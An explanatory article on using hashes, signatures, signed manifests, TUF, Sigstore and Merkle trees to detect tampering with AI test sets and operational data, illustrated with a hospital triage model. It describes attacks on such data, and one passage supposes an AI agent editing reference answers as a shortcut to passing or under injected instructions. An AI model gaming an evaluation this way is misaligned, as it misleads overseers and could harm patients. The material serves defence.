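# Hashes and digital signatures for detecting tampering with AI evaluation and operational data

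## Checksums, hashes, signatures and the datasets they protect

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of almost any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. Changing one character of the file changes the digest. A digital signature is a second short value, which a person makes from the digest with a secret key. Anyone else can check the signature to see who vouched for the file. Both tools are older than modern AI, and engineers use them for software downloads, bank transfers and stored records. They matter for AI because a model learns its behaviour from data, and the evidence that it is fit for use is also data, in a file of questions and answers that somebody could edit.

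Tampering with paper tends to leave marks. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) gives the example of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove an entry unnoticed. But anyone with write access to a digital file can change it without leaving a trace on the disk, so any sign of the change has to come from the data itself.

### A triage model and its data

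A hospital might use an AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The model's developers would adjust its internal numbers until its rankings fit the records of past patients, called *training data*. They would hold back other records as *validation data* to compare different settings during development.

The *evaluation set* consists of the questions, reference answers and labels used to measure the finished model. The hospital's set has 400 cases, each with a description of a patient and the urgency level that a panel of senior doctors agreed on. The hospital will adopt the model only if it matches the panel on at least 360 cases (90 per cent). Suppose it matches on 352. Someone who wants the model to pass can change the reference answers to match the model's in eight of the cases it got wrong. The score rises to 360, and the hospital adopts the model even though it has not improved.

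*Operational data* is the data a deployed system reads while it works. For the triage system, this includes a table of drug doses that pharmacists update and the system consults whenever it drafts a recommendation. Other systems read retrieved documents, written rules or sensor records. A false dose in the table can reach a patient at the next lookup, without any retraining. Security researchers use the word *poisoning* for planting harmful data so that a model trained on it, or a system reading it, misbehaves.

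The test set should stay the same for months, so any change to it is suspicious. The dose table is much harder to protect because it changes every week for good reasons.

### What could change the files

The simplest cause of altered data is accidental corruption. A failing disk or a noisy network link can flip a bit. In the usual text encoding, the characters 5 and 7 differ by a single bit, so one flip can change a 5 mg dose to 7 mg.

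Someone who steals a password or intercepts a file between two machines changes the file deliberately and without authorization. An insider may well be authorized to change it, such as an employee of the model's supplier who maintains the test set and would like the model to pass. A compromised host, meaning a computer that an intruder controls, is a worse threat because the intruder can alter both the data and the program that is supposed to check it.

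An AI agent with write access, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, is a newer possible source of altered data. The hospital might ask an agent to repair a broken evaluation script and give it access to the whole folder. The agent could then edit the reference answers by mistake, as a shortcut to a passing result, or because an outsider hid instructions in a document it read. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, already includes unexpected changes by a "person or NPE" (non-person entity) in its definition of data integrity. If the operator gives the agent credentials that include the dataset's signing key, the agent's edits can carry a valid signature.

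### Four check values, and who can forge them

A *checksum* is any short value that a program computes from data in order to detect change. The cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a simple and very common one. It treats the file as the coefficients of one enormous polynomial *a*(*x*), divides by a fixed polynomial *p*(*x*) of degree *N*, and keeps the remainder *r*(*x*):

*a*(*x*) · *x*^*N* = *b*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

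The quotient *b*(*x*) is discarded. In the popular version, CRC32, the remainder is 32 bits long. The method is fast and provably catches common accidents such as one or two flipped bits or a short burst of errors.

A CRC offers no defence against deliberate tampering. *Reversing CRC* (Stigge, Plötz and colleagues, 2006) shows how to make a file yield any chosen CRC, a method intended for legitimate uses such as firmware with a hard-wired checksum. If an attacker appends *N* bits, which form a polynomial *e*(*x*), to a file whose current remainder is *r*(*x*), the new remainder is that of (*r*(*x*) + *e*(*x*)) · *x*^*N* after division by *p*(*x*). The attacker knows every other term, so he can choose the new remainder and solve for *e*(*x*). The extra bits need not be at the end of the file. An attacker could therefore change a dose in the hospital's table and keep the CRC32 unchanged by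 adjusting four bytes in a comment field.

A *cryptographic hash* solves this problem because it is a checksum function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies several in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). One of them, SHA-256, pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in turn into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The thief who altered a dose now has no practical way to find any set of bytes that restores the old digest.

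A hash function uses no secret, so anyone can compute a correct digest for a false table. If a hospital keeps the digest in the same folder as the table, an attacker who can write to that folder can replace both, and they will still match. Detecting tampering therefore depends on the *reference digest*, the trusted digest against which later ones are compared, and on who can change it.

A *message authentication code*, or MAC, brings in a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the data together, and the receiver, who has the same key, repeats the computation. The best-known design, HMAC, builds the tag *T* from an ordinary hash function *H*, the message *M* and a key *K*₀ that has been fitted to the function's block size:

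*T* = *H*( (*K*₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*( (*K*₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ *M* ) )

The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed, public patterns. Only someone with the key can feasibly produce a valid tag for an altered table, but the receiver also has the key. The assurance therefore does not transfer to third parties (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*). If a wrong dose harms a patient and the pharmacy denies having sent it, the tag cannot prove that the pharmacy did, because the triage server could also have made the tag.

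A *digital signature* uses two keys, one private and one public. The signer hashes the data, then uses a signing algorithm and the private key to sign the digest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to sign. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a valid signature can serve as evidence to a third party that the claimed signer produced it, though this depends on the private key staying secret. The checker must also know whose public key it is. This is usually confirmed by certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the link between a key and a name.

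| Check value | Changes it reveals | What the checker needs | Who can get a false file past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | Accidental errors | The original CRC | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Cryptographic hash | Accidental and deliberate changes | A reference digest from a safe place | Anyone who can replace the reference digest |
| MAC | Changes by anyone without the shared key | The shared secret key | Any holder of that key, the checker included |
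| Digital signature | Changes by anyone without the private key | The signer's public key | The signer, or a thief of the private key |

### The basic routine

On the day the panel approves the 400 cases, the hospital's data manager computes the file's SHA-256 digest. She stores the digest on a server with a different administrator or in the printed minutes of the meeting, so that the people and programs that can edit the test set cannot also edit the digest. Before each evaluation, the test program recomputes the file's digest and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the program stops the evaluation and someone investigates the cause.

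It is easy to make mistakes when checking a file against its digest. If someone computes the digest after the tampering, it will match the tampered version. A program can also check one copy and load another, or check the right copy but load it after someone has changed it. On a compromised host, an intruder can make the program report a match whatever the file contains, so it is safer to run the comparison on a different machine.

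A mismatch shows only that something among the 400 cases has changed. It doesn't identify the case or restore the old text. The hospital needs a clean backup to repair the data, and separate digests for separate parts of the data if it wants to locate the damage. A *manifest* usually holds these digests. It is a file that lists a dataset's parts with their digests, version and signer. Once the manager has signed the manifest, it can be sent with the data, because a thief who edits it cannot forge the manager's signature on the new version. The thief can still substitute last year's dose table and its manifest, whose signature remains valid, so the triage system must also check that the version is current.

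### Unchanged, genuine and true

Integrity, authenticity and correctness are easy to confuse. *Integrity* means that the data is unchanged, *authenticity* that it comes from the claimed source, and *correctness* that it describes the world accurately. NIST's *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020) lists authentication of data integrity and of its source as separate services. Hashing addresses only integrity, while a MAC or a signature adds evidence about the source. No cryptographic tool addresses correctness. If a pharmacist types 50 mg when she meant 5 mg and signs the table, every later check will pass.

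A hash comparison detects any change to the data, whether or not it was authorised. NIST's glossary defines *data integrity* more narrowly, as the property that data has not been altered "in an unauthorized manner". If a pharmacist corrects her own mistake in a table, the digest changes just as it would after an attack. Someone then has to record that the correction was an *authorised revision*, a change approved by a person entitled to make it, and issue a new reference digest. The need for this step is the main practical limit of the method, and it arises every week for a table that changes weekly.

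### Where the idea came from

Haber and Stornetta, researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, wanted a way to prove that a document existed on a certain day, as an inventor may need to do. The inventor could send a copy to a time-stamping service, but this would reveal the document to the service and require a great deal of storage. Haber and Stornetta first improved on this by having the inventor send only a hash of the document. They then had the service add the date, sign the result and send it back, so that the service no longer needed to keep any records.

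A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta had each certificate contain material from the previous one, including hashes. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into a chain of certificates that its customers already hold, which would require two different inputs with the same hash. The service could then cheat only by fabricating an entire chain, long enough to wear out whoever is checking. If the hospital time-stamps the digest of its 400 cases before the supplier delivers the model, it can later show that nobody rewrote the answers to suit the model.

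Researchers applied these tools to machine learning as a whole much later. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) described VAMP, a Microsoft design adapted from an earlier system for authenticating photographs and video. They observed that training data circulates in many copies with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website" to authenticate it (MD5 is an older hash function). In VAMP, the creator of a dataset hashes the data and the labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it. Software is hashed and signed too, because an altered training program can introduce a flaw into a model even when the data is clean. Before training, the developer verifies every signature and recomputes every hash. Afterwards she makes a manifest for the finished model that refers to the manifests of everything used to make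 it, so that a buyer such as the hospital could trace the model to its sources. A public ledger records the order in which manifests appeared, because the time on a signature comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker might have set.

Stokes and colleagues built this as a web service and tried it on test cases, but they reported no trial against an attacker. They also assumed that the computers running it, the ledger and the certificate authorities were all secure, so their analysis does not cover a compromised host. The word "preventing" in their title is too strong, because their checks catch changes made after the creator signs but cannot detect records that were poisoned earlier. Within that limit, the checks have an advantage over the statistical detectors that other researchers had proposed, which search for suspicious training examples but miss some poisoned ones and flag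 some clean ones. A hash comparison shows with near certainty whether the data has changed since signing, though this is a much narrower question.

VAMP's three main tasks are to protect the training and validation data, the software and the trained model. Protecting the evaluation set is an optional fourth task, on the grounds that poisoning attacks mostly target training. This order makes sense for a model's developer, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Eight edited answers in the evaluation data would let a failing model pass and be used on the ward, and hashing the training files would not reveal those edits.

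## What a hash and a signature prove, and on what assumptions

When the hospital's test program finds that a file's digest equals the reference digest, it treats the file as unchanged. A match does not strictly prove this. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests and there is no limit to the number of possible files, so many different files must share a digest. The check is reliable only because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. The difficulty of the search depends on whether the attacker can choose both files or only one.

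### Who chooses the file

NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function *H* should have:

- *Preimage resistance*: given a randomly chosen digest *d*, nobody can feasibly find a file *M* with *H*(*M*) = *d*.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given a file *M*, nobody can feasibly find a different file *M*′ with *H*(*M*′) = *H*(*M*).
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

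An outsider who wants to alter the hospital's dose table unnoticed needs a second preimage, which is a different table with the same digest. The pharmacists wrote the original table and recorded its digest, so he has to match that one value. Each false table he tries has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so he should expect to try about 2^256 of them. A machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need nearly 4 × 10^51 years.

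The true figure is somewhat lower for long files, because an attacker can aim for any of the running values that SHA-256 produces between blocks, as John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005. NIST therefore puts the second-preimage strength at 256 − *L* bits, where *L* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks. A one-gigabyte file has about 2^24 blocks, so an attack would take about 2^232 tries, which is still far out of reach.

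Preimage resistance matters when the data is secret. If the hospital publishes the digest of its 400 cases before it invites bids, suppliers cannot work back from the digest to the cases. But this protection fails if somebody can guess the input. If the hospital published a separate digest for each reference answer, and there were five urgency levels, a supplier could hash all five and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each answer before hashing it and keep the string secret until the answers are due to be released.

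### The birthday bound

A dishonest publisher has an easier task because he can choose both files. The supplier who maintains the test set could prepare an honest version and a doctored one with the same digest, have the panel approve the honest one, and then substitute the doctored one. Any shared digest will do, so he needs only a collision.

The work this takes follows from the birthday problem, the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer is only 23, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Files form pairs in the same way. If a hash function gives *n*-bit digests that behave like random numbers, the chance of at least one match among *k* different files is about

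*P* ≈ 1 − e^(−*k*² / 2^(*n*+1))

The chance that at least two of *k* different files share the same *n*-bit hash reaches one half when *k* is about 1.18 × 2^(*n*/2). For CRC-32, that is about 77,000 files. A collection of a million different images would contain more than a hundred pairs with the same CRC-32 by accident, so it is unsuitable for identifying files in a large dataset. For SHA-256, an even chance takes about 4 × 10^38 files. NIST accordingly rates its collision strength at 128 bits, half the length of the digest.

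The supplier can use this bound to attack a short digest. He finds 16 places in the honest test set where an extra space would make no difference. Adding or omitting each space gives him 65,536 versions of the honest set, and he does the same with the doctored one. He can then pair an honest version with a doctored one in 2^32 ways, so an ideal 32-bit hash would give him a matching pair with a probability of about 63 per cent. Against SHA-256 he would need about 2^128 versions of each set, which would take the imaginary machine above more than ten trillion years.

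| Function | Digest length | Files for an even chance of an accidental match | Tries to match a given file by brute force | Known shortcuts for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-32 | 32 bits | 77,000 | 2^32 | Simple algebra matches any file |
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2 × 10^19 | 2^128 | Collisions in seconds on a laptop |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 1 × 10^24 | 2^160 | Collisions in about 2^63 steps |
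| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 4 × 10^38 | 2^256 | None of practical use |

### What MD5 and SHA-1 still protect

MD5 and SHA-1, another old hash function, are no longer collision-resistant. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. A serious attack on SHA-1 followed in 2005, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. When NIST (2022) reviewed its hash standard, it called the attacks on SHA-1 "increasingly severe and practical" and cited *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), in which Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind of collision. In their attack, the attacker chooses two files and appends calculated blocks to each until the digests match. They estimated the cost at about $45,000. The supplier could therefore give two different answer tables the same SHA-1 digest, as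 long as the file format has somewhere to hide the extra blocks.

These collisions defeat any check in which the attacker helped make the original file, and they also defeat signatures. If the hospital's data manager signs the MD5 digest of a file that the supplier drafted, her signature will be equally valid for the supplier's other version. In 2008 researchers used an MD5 collision in this way. They got a certificate authority to sign an ordinary website certificate, then copied the signature onto a certificate that let them issue certificates for any website.

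A collision does not help an outsider replace a file that someone else made. The best published method for finding an MD5 preimage takes about 2^123 steps, which is hardly better than brute force. An MD5 digest that an honest curator published ten years ago is therefore still good evidence that nobody has altered the file since. But the curator's honesty is not enough if the dataset came from many contributors. One of them could have prepared two images with the same MD5 digest, submitted the harmless one, and replaced it with the harmful one on a download site years later.

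NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013, and NIST (2022) set 31 December 2030 as the end date for its remaining uses. NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) would remove SHA-1 from the standard. A draft of NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* proposes a schedule for retiring hash functions with 224-bit digests. Anyone who already uses SHA-256 can keep using it.

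### What a valid signature establishes

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. The attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any number of messages he chooses. He wins if he produces a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. The scheme is *unforgeable* if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An attacker who finds a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can win by asking for a signature on the harmless file and attaching it to the harmful one. This is why NIST describes collision resistance as necessary for signatures.

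Unforgeability does not protect against a thief who has the private key. It also does not protect against someone reusing an old message with its original signature, because the signer did sign that message.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, treats every signed record as a claim, "as attested by identity A", that a model has a certain digest, came from certain inputs or achieved a certain test score. If the supplier signs a statement that its model matched the panel on 360 of the 400 cases, the hospital can be sure that the supplier made the claim, but it still has to decide whether to believe it.

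To check a dataset against a signed manifest, a program verifies the signature with a public key it already trusts, then compares every file's digest with the manifest's entry. If the signature is valid and every digest matches, the files are the ones the signer listed, unless somebody has broken the hash function, forged the signature, obtained the private key or interfered with the checking program.

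Gan and Ghodsi (2025) make similar assumptions in *Sentry*, which describes a system that signs both datasets and models. They assume that an attacker can intercept files on the network, take over the site that hosts them or alter them on the user's disk, but that the signers, the users who run the checks and the key infrastructure are secure. The system checks data as it arrives in the memory of the GPU that will use it, which leaves little time for anyone to change the data between the check and the use.

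A similar gap exists before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after it is finished, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Likewise, the data manager should sign a test set on the day the panel approves it, rather than waiting until she sends it to the supplier.

### What belongs in the manifest

A signature protects only what is in the manifest, and an attacker can exploit whatever the signer left out. The table lists what a reasonable manifest for the hospital's dose table would contain.

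| Field | Example | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name | Adult dose table | Substitute another dataset that the same person signed, such as the children's dose table |
| Version number | 48 | Pass off an old table as the current one |
| Digest of the previous manifest | SHA-256 of manifest 47 | With a stolen key, replace an earlier version and leave no break in the history |
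| File paths and digests | doses.csv with its SHA-256 | Edit a file, or exchange the contents of two files |
| File lengths | 182,406 bytes | Send an endless file that fills the disk before the check can finish |
| Issue and expiry dates | 1 and 8 December 2026 | Keep supplying version 48 after the pharmacists have issued version 49 |
| Signer | Chief pharmacist, with a key number | Sign a false table with some other valid key and hope that nobody checks whose it is |

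Some of these fields need to be backed by rules in the checking program. An attacker can type the chief pharmacist's name into his own manifest, so the program needs its own rule about which key may sign which dataset. It should also reject any file that is in the folder but not in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could leave every listed file unchanged and add a second dose table, which the triage system would load along with the first.

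Each manifest includes the digest of the previous one, which links the versions into a chain, much as Haber and Stornetta linked their time-stamp certificates. Someone who steals the key can still issue a second version 48. But two departments that hold different versions will see the difference if they compare manifests, and every later manifest will belong to only one of the two chains.

The signer and the checker must also agree on exactly how to write the fields as bytes. If they don't, a harmless difference in spacing can make a genuine manifest fail. Ambiguity can be dangerous too. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes signed manifests for a collection of traffic recordings and protects each recording with the formula

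ℓ = SHA-256( id ‖ *y* ‖ *h*_wav ‖ *h*_feat )

Here *y* is the label, and the last two terms are the digests of the sound file and of the features computed from it. If the terms were simply joined, record 1 with label 12 and record 11 with label 2 would both begin with "112". An attacker could then change both the record number and the label without changing ℓ, so a program that uses the formula needs fixed-length fields or unambiguous separators.

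Signing one manifest for the whole dataset is better than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could, for example, combine this week's dose table with last week's table of units. Both files would be genuine, but the doses could be wrong by a factor of a thousand if the pharmacists had switched from milligrams to micrograms in between.

### Replay of old versions

In a *replay* attack, somebody presents an old version of the data with its original, valid signature. Pharmacists may have withdrawn the old dose table because it contained a dangerous error. An old test set may include questions that the supplier has since used for training, so the model scores higher than it should. A compromised distributor can likewise supply last year's version of a signed model. The Coalition for Secure AI's statement that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk of such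 a distributor altering a model is fair, but it does not cover replay.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for distributing software updates that Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues introduced in 2010. It addresses replay with four kinds of signed file:

- The *root* file lists the public keys that may sign the other files, and how many signatures each file needs.
- The *targets* file lists the data files with their lengths and digests.
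- The *snapshot* file gives the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
- The *timestamp* file identifies the current snapshot and expires quickly, often within a day.

A triage server that uses TUF stores the highest version number it has accepted. If it has accepted version 48, it will reject version 47 even though the signature is valid. This check does not help if an attacker blocks version 49 and keeps supplying version 48, which TUF's designers call a *freeze* attack. The server detects this when the timestamp file expires and no valid replacement arrives. A newly installed server has no stored version number, so it depends on the expiry dates alone. The server's clock and stored version number also need protection, because an intruder who can reset them can replay old data.

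Short expiry times can cause problems during network outages. If the hospital's network fails for two days and the timestamp lasts for one, the triage system must either use a table that may be out of date or work without it. For a test set that should stay the same for months, the hospital can avoid the problem by writing the exact version and digest into the evaluation plan.

TUF also limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be on a networked computer because it is used often, but it cannot authorise new data files. The root keys can stay offline, held by several people. If a thief takes the timestamp key, the required number of root key holders can sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key.

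### Where the digest and the key come from

A signed manifest can safely be stored in the same folder as the data, where an unsigned digest would give no protection against tampering. But the checker needs an authentic copy of the public key, and a copy kept in that folder would be no safer than the digest. An attacker could make a new key pair, sign a false manifest and leave the new public key for the checker to find.

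The hospital can obtain the supplier's key through a separate channel, such as a signed contract or a meeting in person. It can also accept the key that comes with the first delivery and require the same key from then on. The second method detects later substitutions but not an attack on the first delivery.

Certificates let strangers check each other's signatures without such arrangements. A certificate contains a name, a public key and a period of validity, all signed by a certificate authority. The checker needs only the authority's public key, which usually comes with the operating system or the checking software. But the checker has to trust every authority whose key it accepts not to issue a certificate to an impostor.

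If a thief steals a private key, the authority can *revoke* the certificate by adding it to a published list of certificates that are no longer valid. If checkers then rejected every signature made with that key, they would invalidate years of genuine manifests. But if they accepted all signatures dated before the theft, the thief could back-date forgeries, because the date in a signature normally comes from the signer's own clock. Independent time-stamps solve this problem because they come from a service outside the thief's control. If the service recorded a manifest in May and the thief stole the key in June, the hospital can still trust that manifest.

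In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the software inside the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed it in the normal way. A short-lived certificate would have made no difference, because the signer was authentic and the software was already corrupt. The attack is therefore not a good example of what a leaked key can do, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites it as one when recommending certificates that expire soon after signing, so that there is no long-lived key to steal.

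### Signing with an account, and recording it in public

Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, uses short-lived certificates. To sign a manifest, a pharmacist logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Her computer makes a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to her account. Her computer signs the manifest, sends a record of the signature to a public log and discards the private key. A checker can later confirm that she signed while the certificate was valid.

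Whoever checks the signature must know which account to expect. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software has defaults for hashing and signing but none for verification, because there are no sensible ones. The user must specify the signer's identity and the company that confirms it. A script that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would accept one from anybody with a Google account.

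Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but anyone who takes over the pharmacist's account can sign as her. Sigstore also issues certificates to automated processes, such as a GitHub workflow that publishes a new dataset whenever someone changes the files. An AI agent with permission to edit that workflow could obtain a valid signature without seeing a key.

The public log is meant to expose such misuse. It is a *transparency log*, which means the operator can add entries but nobody can secretly alter or remove them. It uses a tree of hashes to provide short proofs that a certain entry is in the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's unchanged. The checking software accepts a signature only with proof that it is in the log, so an impostor has to leave a public record of every forgery he wants people to accept.

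Sigstore's documentation advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, because an entry that the pharmacist does not recognise means someone else has signed in her name. If she never looks, the false table will pass every check, and the entry will be useful only in a later investigation. Entries in the public log also reveal who signed and when, so a hospital may prefer to run a private copy of the service, which the software supports, although fewer outsiders can then watch the log.

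A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different group of users. The users would discover this only by comparing what they had received, or by relying on independent witnesses who sign the state of the log after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. Google's announcement of the first stable version of the signing library therefore goes too far when it says the log makes "split-view attacks", which show different data to different users, impossible. Even an honest log can contain two validly signed manifests for the same dataset, so a distributor could send one to the hospital and the other to its auditor, though anyone who searched the log for the discrepancy could see it.

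Like other signing systems, Sigstore needs a starting point for trust, since its users need authentic keys for the certificate authority and the log. Sigstore distributes those keys through TUF.

### Whether model signing covers datasets

The main standard for signing AI files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its digest and contains one signature over the whole list. The signer can use Sigstore, a certificate from a company's own authority, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. The last two provide no outside evidence of who the signer is, so the checker must establish that separately.

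Maruseac and colleagues write that one signature can cover datasets together with model weights and configuration files. Google wrote about extending the approach to datasets in the future, and the Coalition for Secure AI wrote that it could apply to them "once the software components are in place". In July 2025, *From Model to Trust*, the abstract of a SciPy conference talk, described an extension to datasets. These accounts are compatible. The software hashes whatever files are in a folder, so the hospital could sign its 400 cases with it today, but its designers made it for models and it does not provide everything a changing dataset needs.

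The documentation for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, describes a list of file paths and digests, a label for the type of statement and a space for further information, which the developers intend to use for model descriptions. It mentions no version number, expiry date or digest of the previous manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that the format has room for details such as a model's version. But if the hospital added a version number, it would also have to write the program that remembers the last version and rejects older ones. Without that program, an attacker could replay an older dose table that has a valid OMS signature.

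The software also ignores files belonging to Git, the version-control system, by default. This is reasonable because Git often changes its own files, but a program that loads anything from those folders should not assume that the signature covers it. Google called version 1.0 stable, but the package listing for version 1.1.1 still classes the software as "Alpha", the usual term for an early release.

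### Post-quantum signatures

The most common signature schemes today are RSA and those that use elliptic curves, such as ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to derive the private key from the public key, and whoever controlled the computer could then sign anything with that key. Nobody has built such a machine, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

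Quantum computers would do much less damage to hash functions. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching, would reduce the work of finding a second preimage for SHA-256 from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128. Dahme therefore keeps SHA-256 for the recordings and replaces only the signature on the manifest.

The replacement is ML-DSA, one of the first three post-quantum standards that NIST (2024) released, with the number FIPS 204. In simplified form, its public key consists of a matrix *A* and a vector *t* = *As*₁ + *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are secret vectors with small entries. To sign a message, the signer chooses a random vector *y* and computes *w* = *Ay*. She hashes the message with the leading digits of *w* to get a challenge *c*, then publishes *c* and *z* = *y* + *cs*₁ as the signature. The checker computes

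*Az* − *ct* = *w* − *cs*₂

Because *cs*₂ is small, the result has the same leading digits as *w*, and hashing those digits with the message gives *c* again. The signer starts over with a new *y* whenever *z* would reveal something about *s*₁ or the leading digits would not match. Cryptographers know of no efficient way to recover the secret vectors from *A* and *t*, even with a quantum computer.

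The main drawback is size:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The difference in signature size hardly matters for a manifest, because one signature of about three kilobytes covers the entire dataset. It matters more for small records that each need a signature. A bedside sensor that signed one reading a second would produce about 5.5 megabytes of ECDSA signatures a day, or 286 megabytes with ML-DSA-65. NIST is preparing a more compact scheme called FN-DSA, but in mid-2026 the security firm Encryption Consulting still described the FN-DSA standard, FIPS 206, as a draft.

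*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the changeover. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes. The most important US federal systems must move sooner. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that an executive order requires them to use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Products may not be ready in time. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) says that MITRE, a US research organisation, found that vendors were already shipping post-quantum key exchange, which protects secret communications, but that signatures lagged behind.

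How urgent this is for a dataset depends on how long its signature has to last. An ECDSA signature on this week's dose table is safe enough, because nobody can forge one yet. Training data and test results may have to serve as evidence for a decade or more, and Dahme warns of a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack, in which somebody collects signed manifests today and forges records once a quantum computer is available. The forger would need only the public key, not the old manifests. An independent record of the digest made before such forgery was possible, such as a printed copy in the minutes of a meeting, would expose a back-dated version, provided that the record did not itself depend on a vulnerable signature.

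Switching to an algorithm that resists quantum computers may conflict with other precautions. A long-lived private key is safest in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases the key. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing software supports such devices, but only with elliptic-curve keys, which a quantum computer could break.

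## Hashing large, reordered and growing datasets

A program can hash the hospital's dose table instantly, but large files take noticeably longer. SHA-256 mixes each block into the result of the one before, so a computer cannot split the work among its processors. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. Anyone who checks such a file before every use has to wait that long each time, and has to hash the whole file again after changing one record.

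Ali and Cassioli (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* that a single digest also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a mismatch does not distinguish one flipped label among 100,000 rows from a much larger change.

The simplest remedy is a signed manifest with a separate digest for each record. For the hospital's 400 cases, the digests take up 12,800 bytes, and the entry that fails to match shows which case changed. For a million records the list grows to 32 MB, and checking even one record against the signature requires the whole list. A *Merkle tree*, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979, reduces the trusted value to a single digest, the *root*, and still lets people check records one at a time.

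### A tree over eight records

Take the first eight cases in the hospital's test set. The program starts by hashing each case to make a *leaf*. For case 6 it computes

ℓ₆ = *H*( "leaf" ‖ 6 ‖ *y*₆ ‖ *d*₆ )

where *y*₆ is the urgency label and *d*₆ is the digest of the patient's description. Each field has a fixed length, so nobody can move characters from one field to the next. The program then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair:

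*n*₅₆ = *H*( "node" ‖ ℓ₅ ‖ ℓ₆ )

It does the same with the four results to get two hashes, and again with those two to get the root *R*. The whole tree has 15 hashes.

Suppose that somebody changes the label of case 6 from level 3 to level 2. Four of the hashes change:

| Level of the tree | Hashes | Changed by the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | ℓ₁ to ℓ₈ | ℓ₆ |
| Pairs | *n*₁₂, *n*₃₄, *n*₅₆, *n*₇₈ | *n*₅₆ |
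| Groups of four | *n*₁₂₃₄, *n*₅₆₇₈ | *n*₅₆₇₈ |
| Root | *R* | *R* |

A program can find the altered case by comparing the original tree with the altered one from the root down. The roots differ, but *n*₁₂₃₄ is the same in both trees, so the change is among cases 5 to 8. Below *n*₅₆₇₈, only *n*₅₆ differs, and below *n*₅₆, only ℓ₆ differs, so case 6 was altered. The program needs the original tree or an authentic copy of the data from which to rebuild it. With only the original root, it can tell whether the data changed but not which case.

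The root is enough to check a single case, however. Suppose an auditor has *R* from a signed manifest and wants to know whether case 6 is genuine. The hospital sends her the case and three hashes, ℓ₅, *n*₇₈ and *n*₁₂₃₄, which are called an *inclusion proof*. She hashes the case to get ℓ₆, combines it with ℓ₅ to get *n*₅₆, combines that with *n*₇₈, and combines the result with *n*₁₂₃₄. If she gets *R*, the case is the one in the signed dataset, because a false case would need a hash collision to give the same root.

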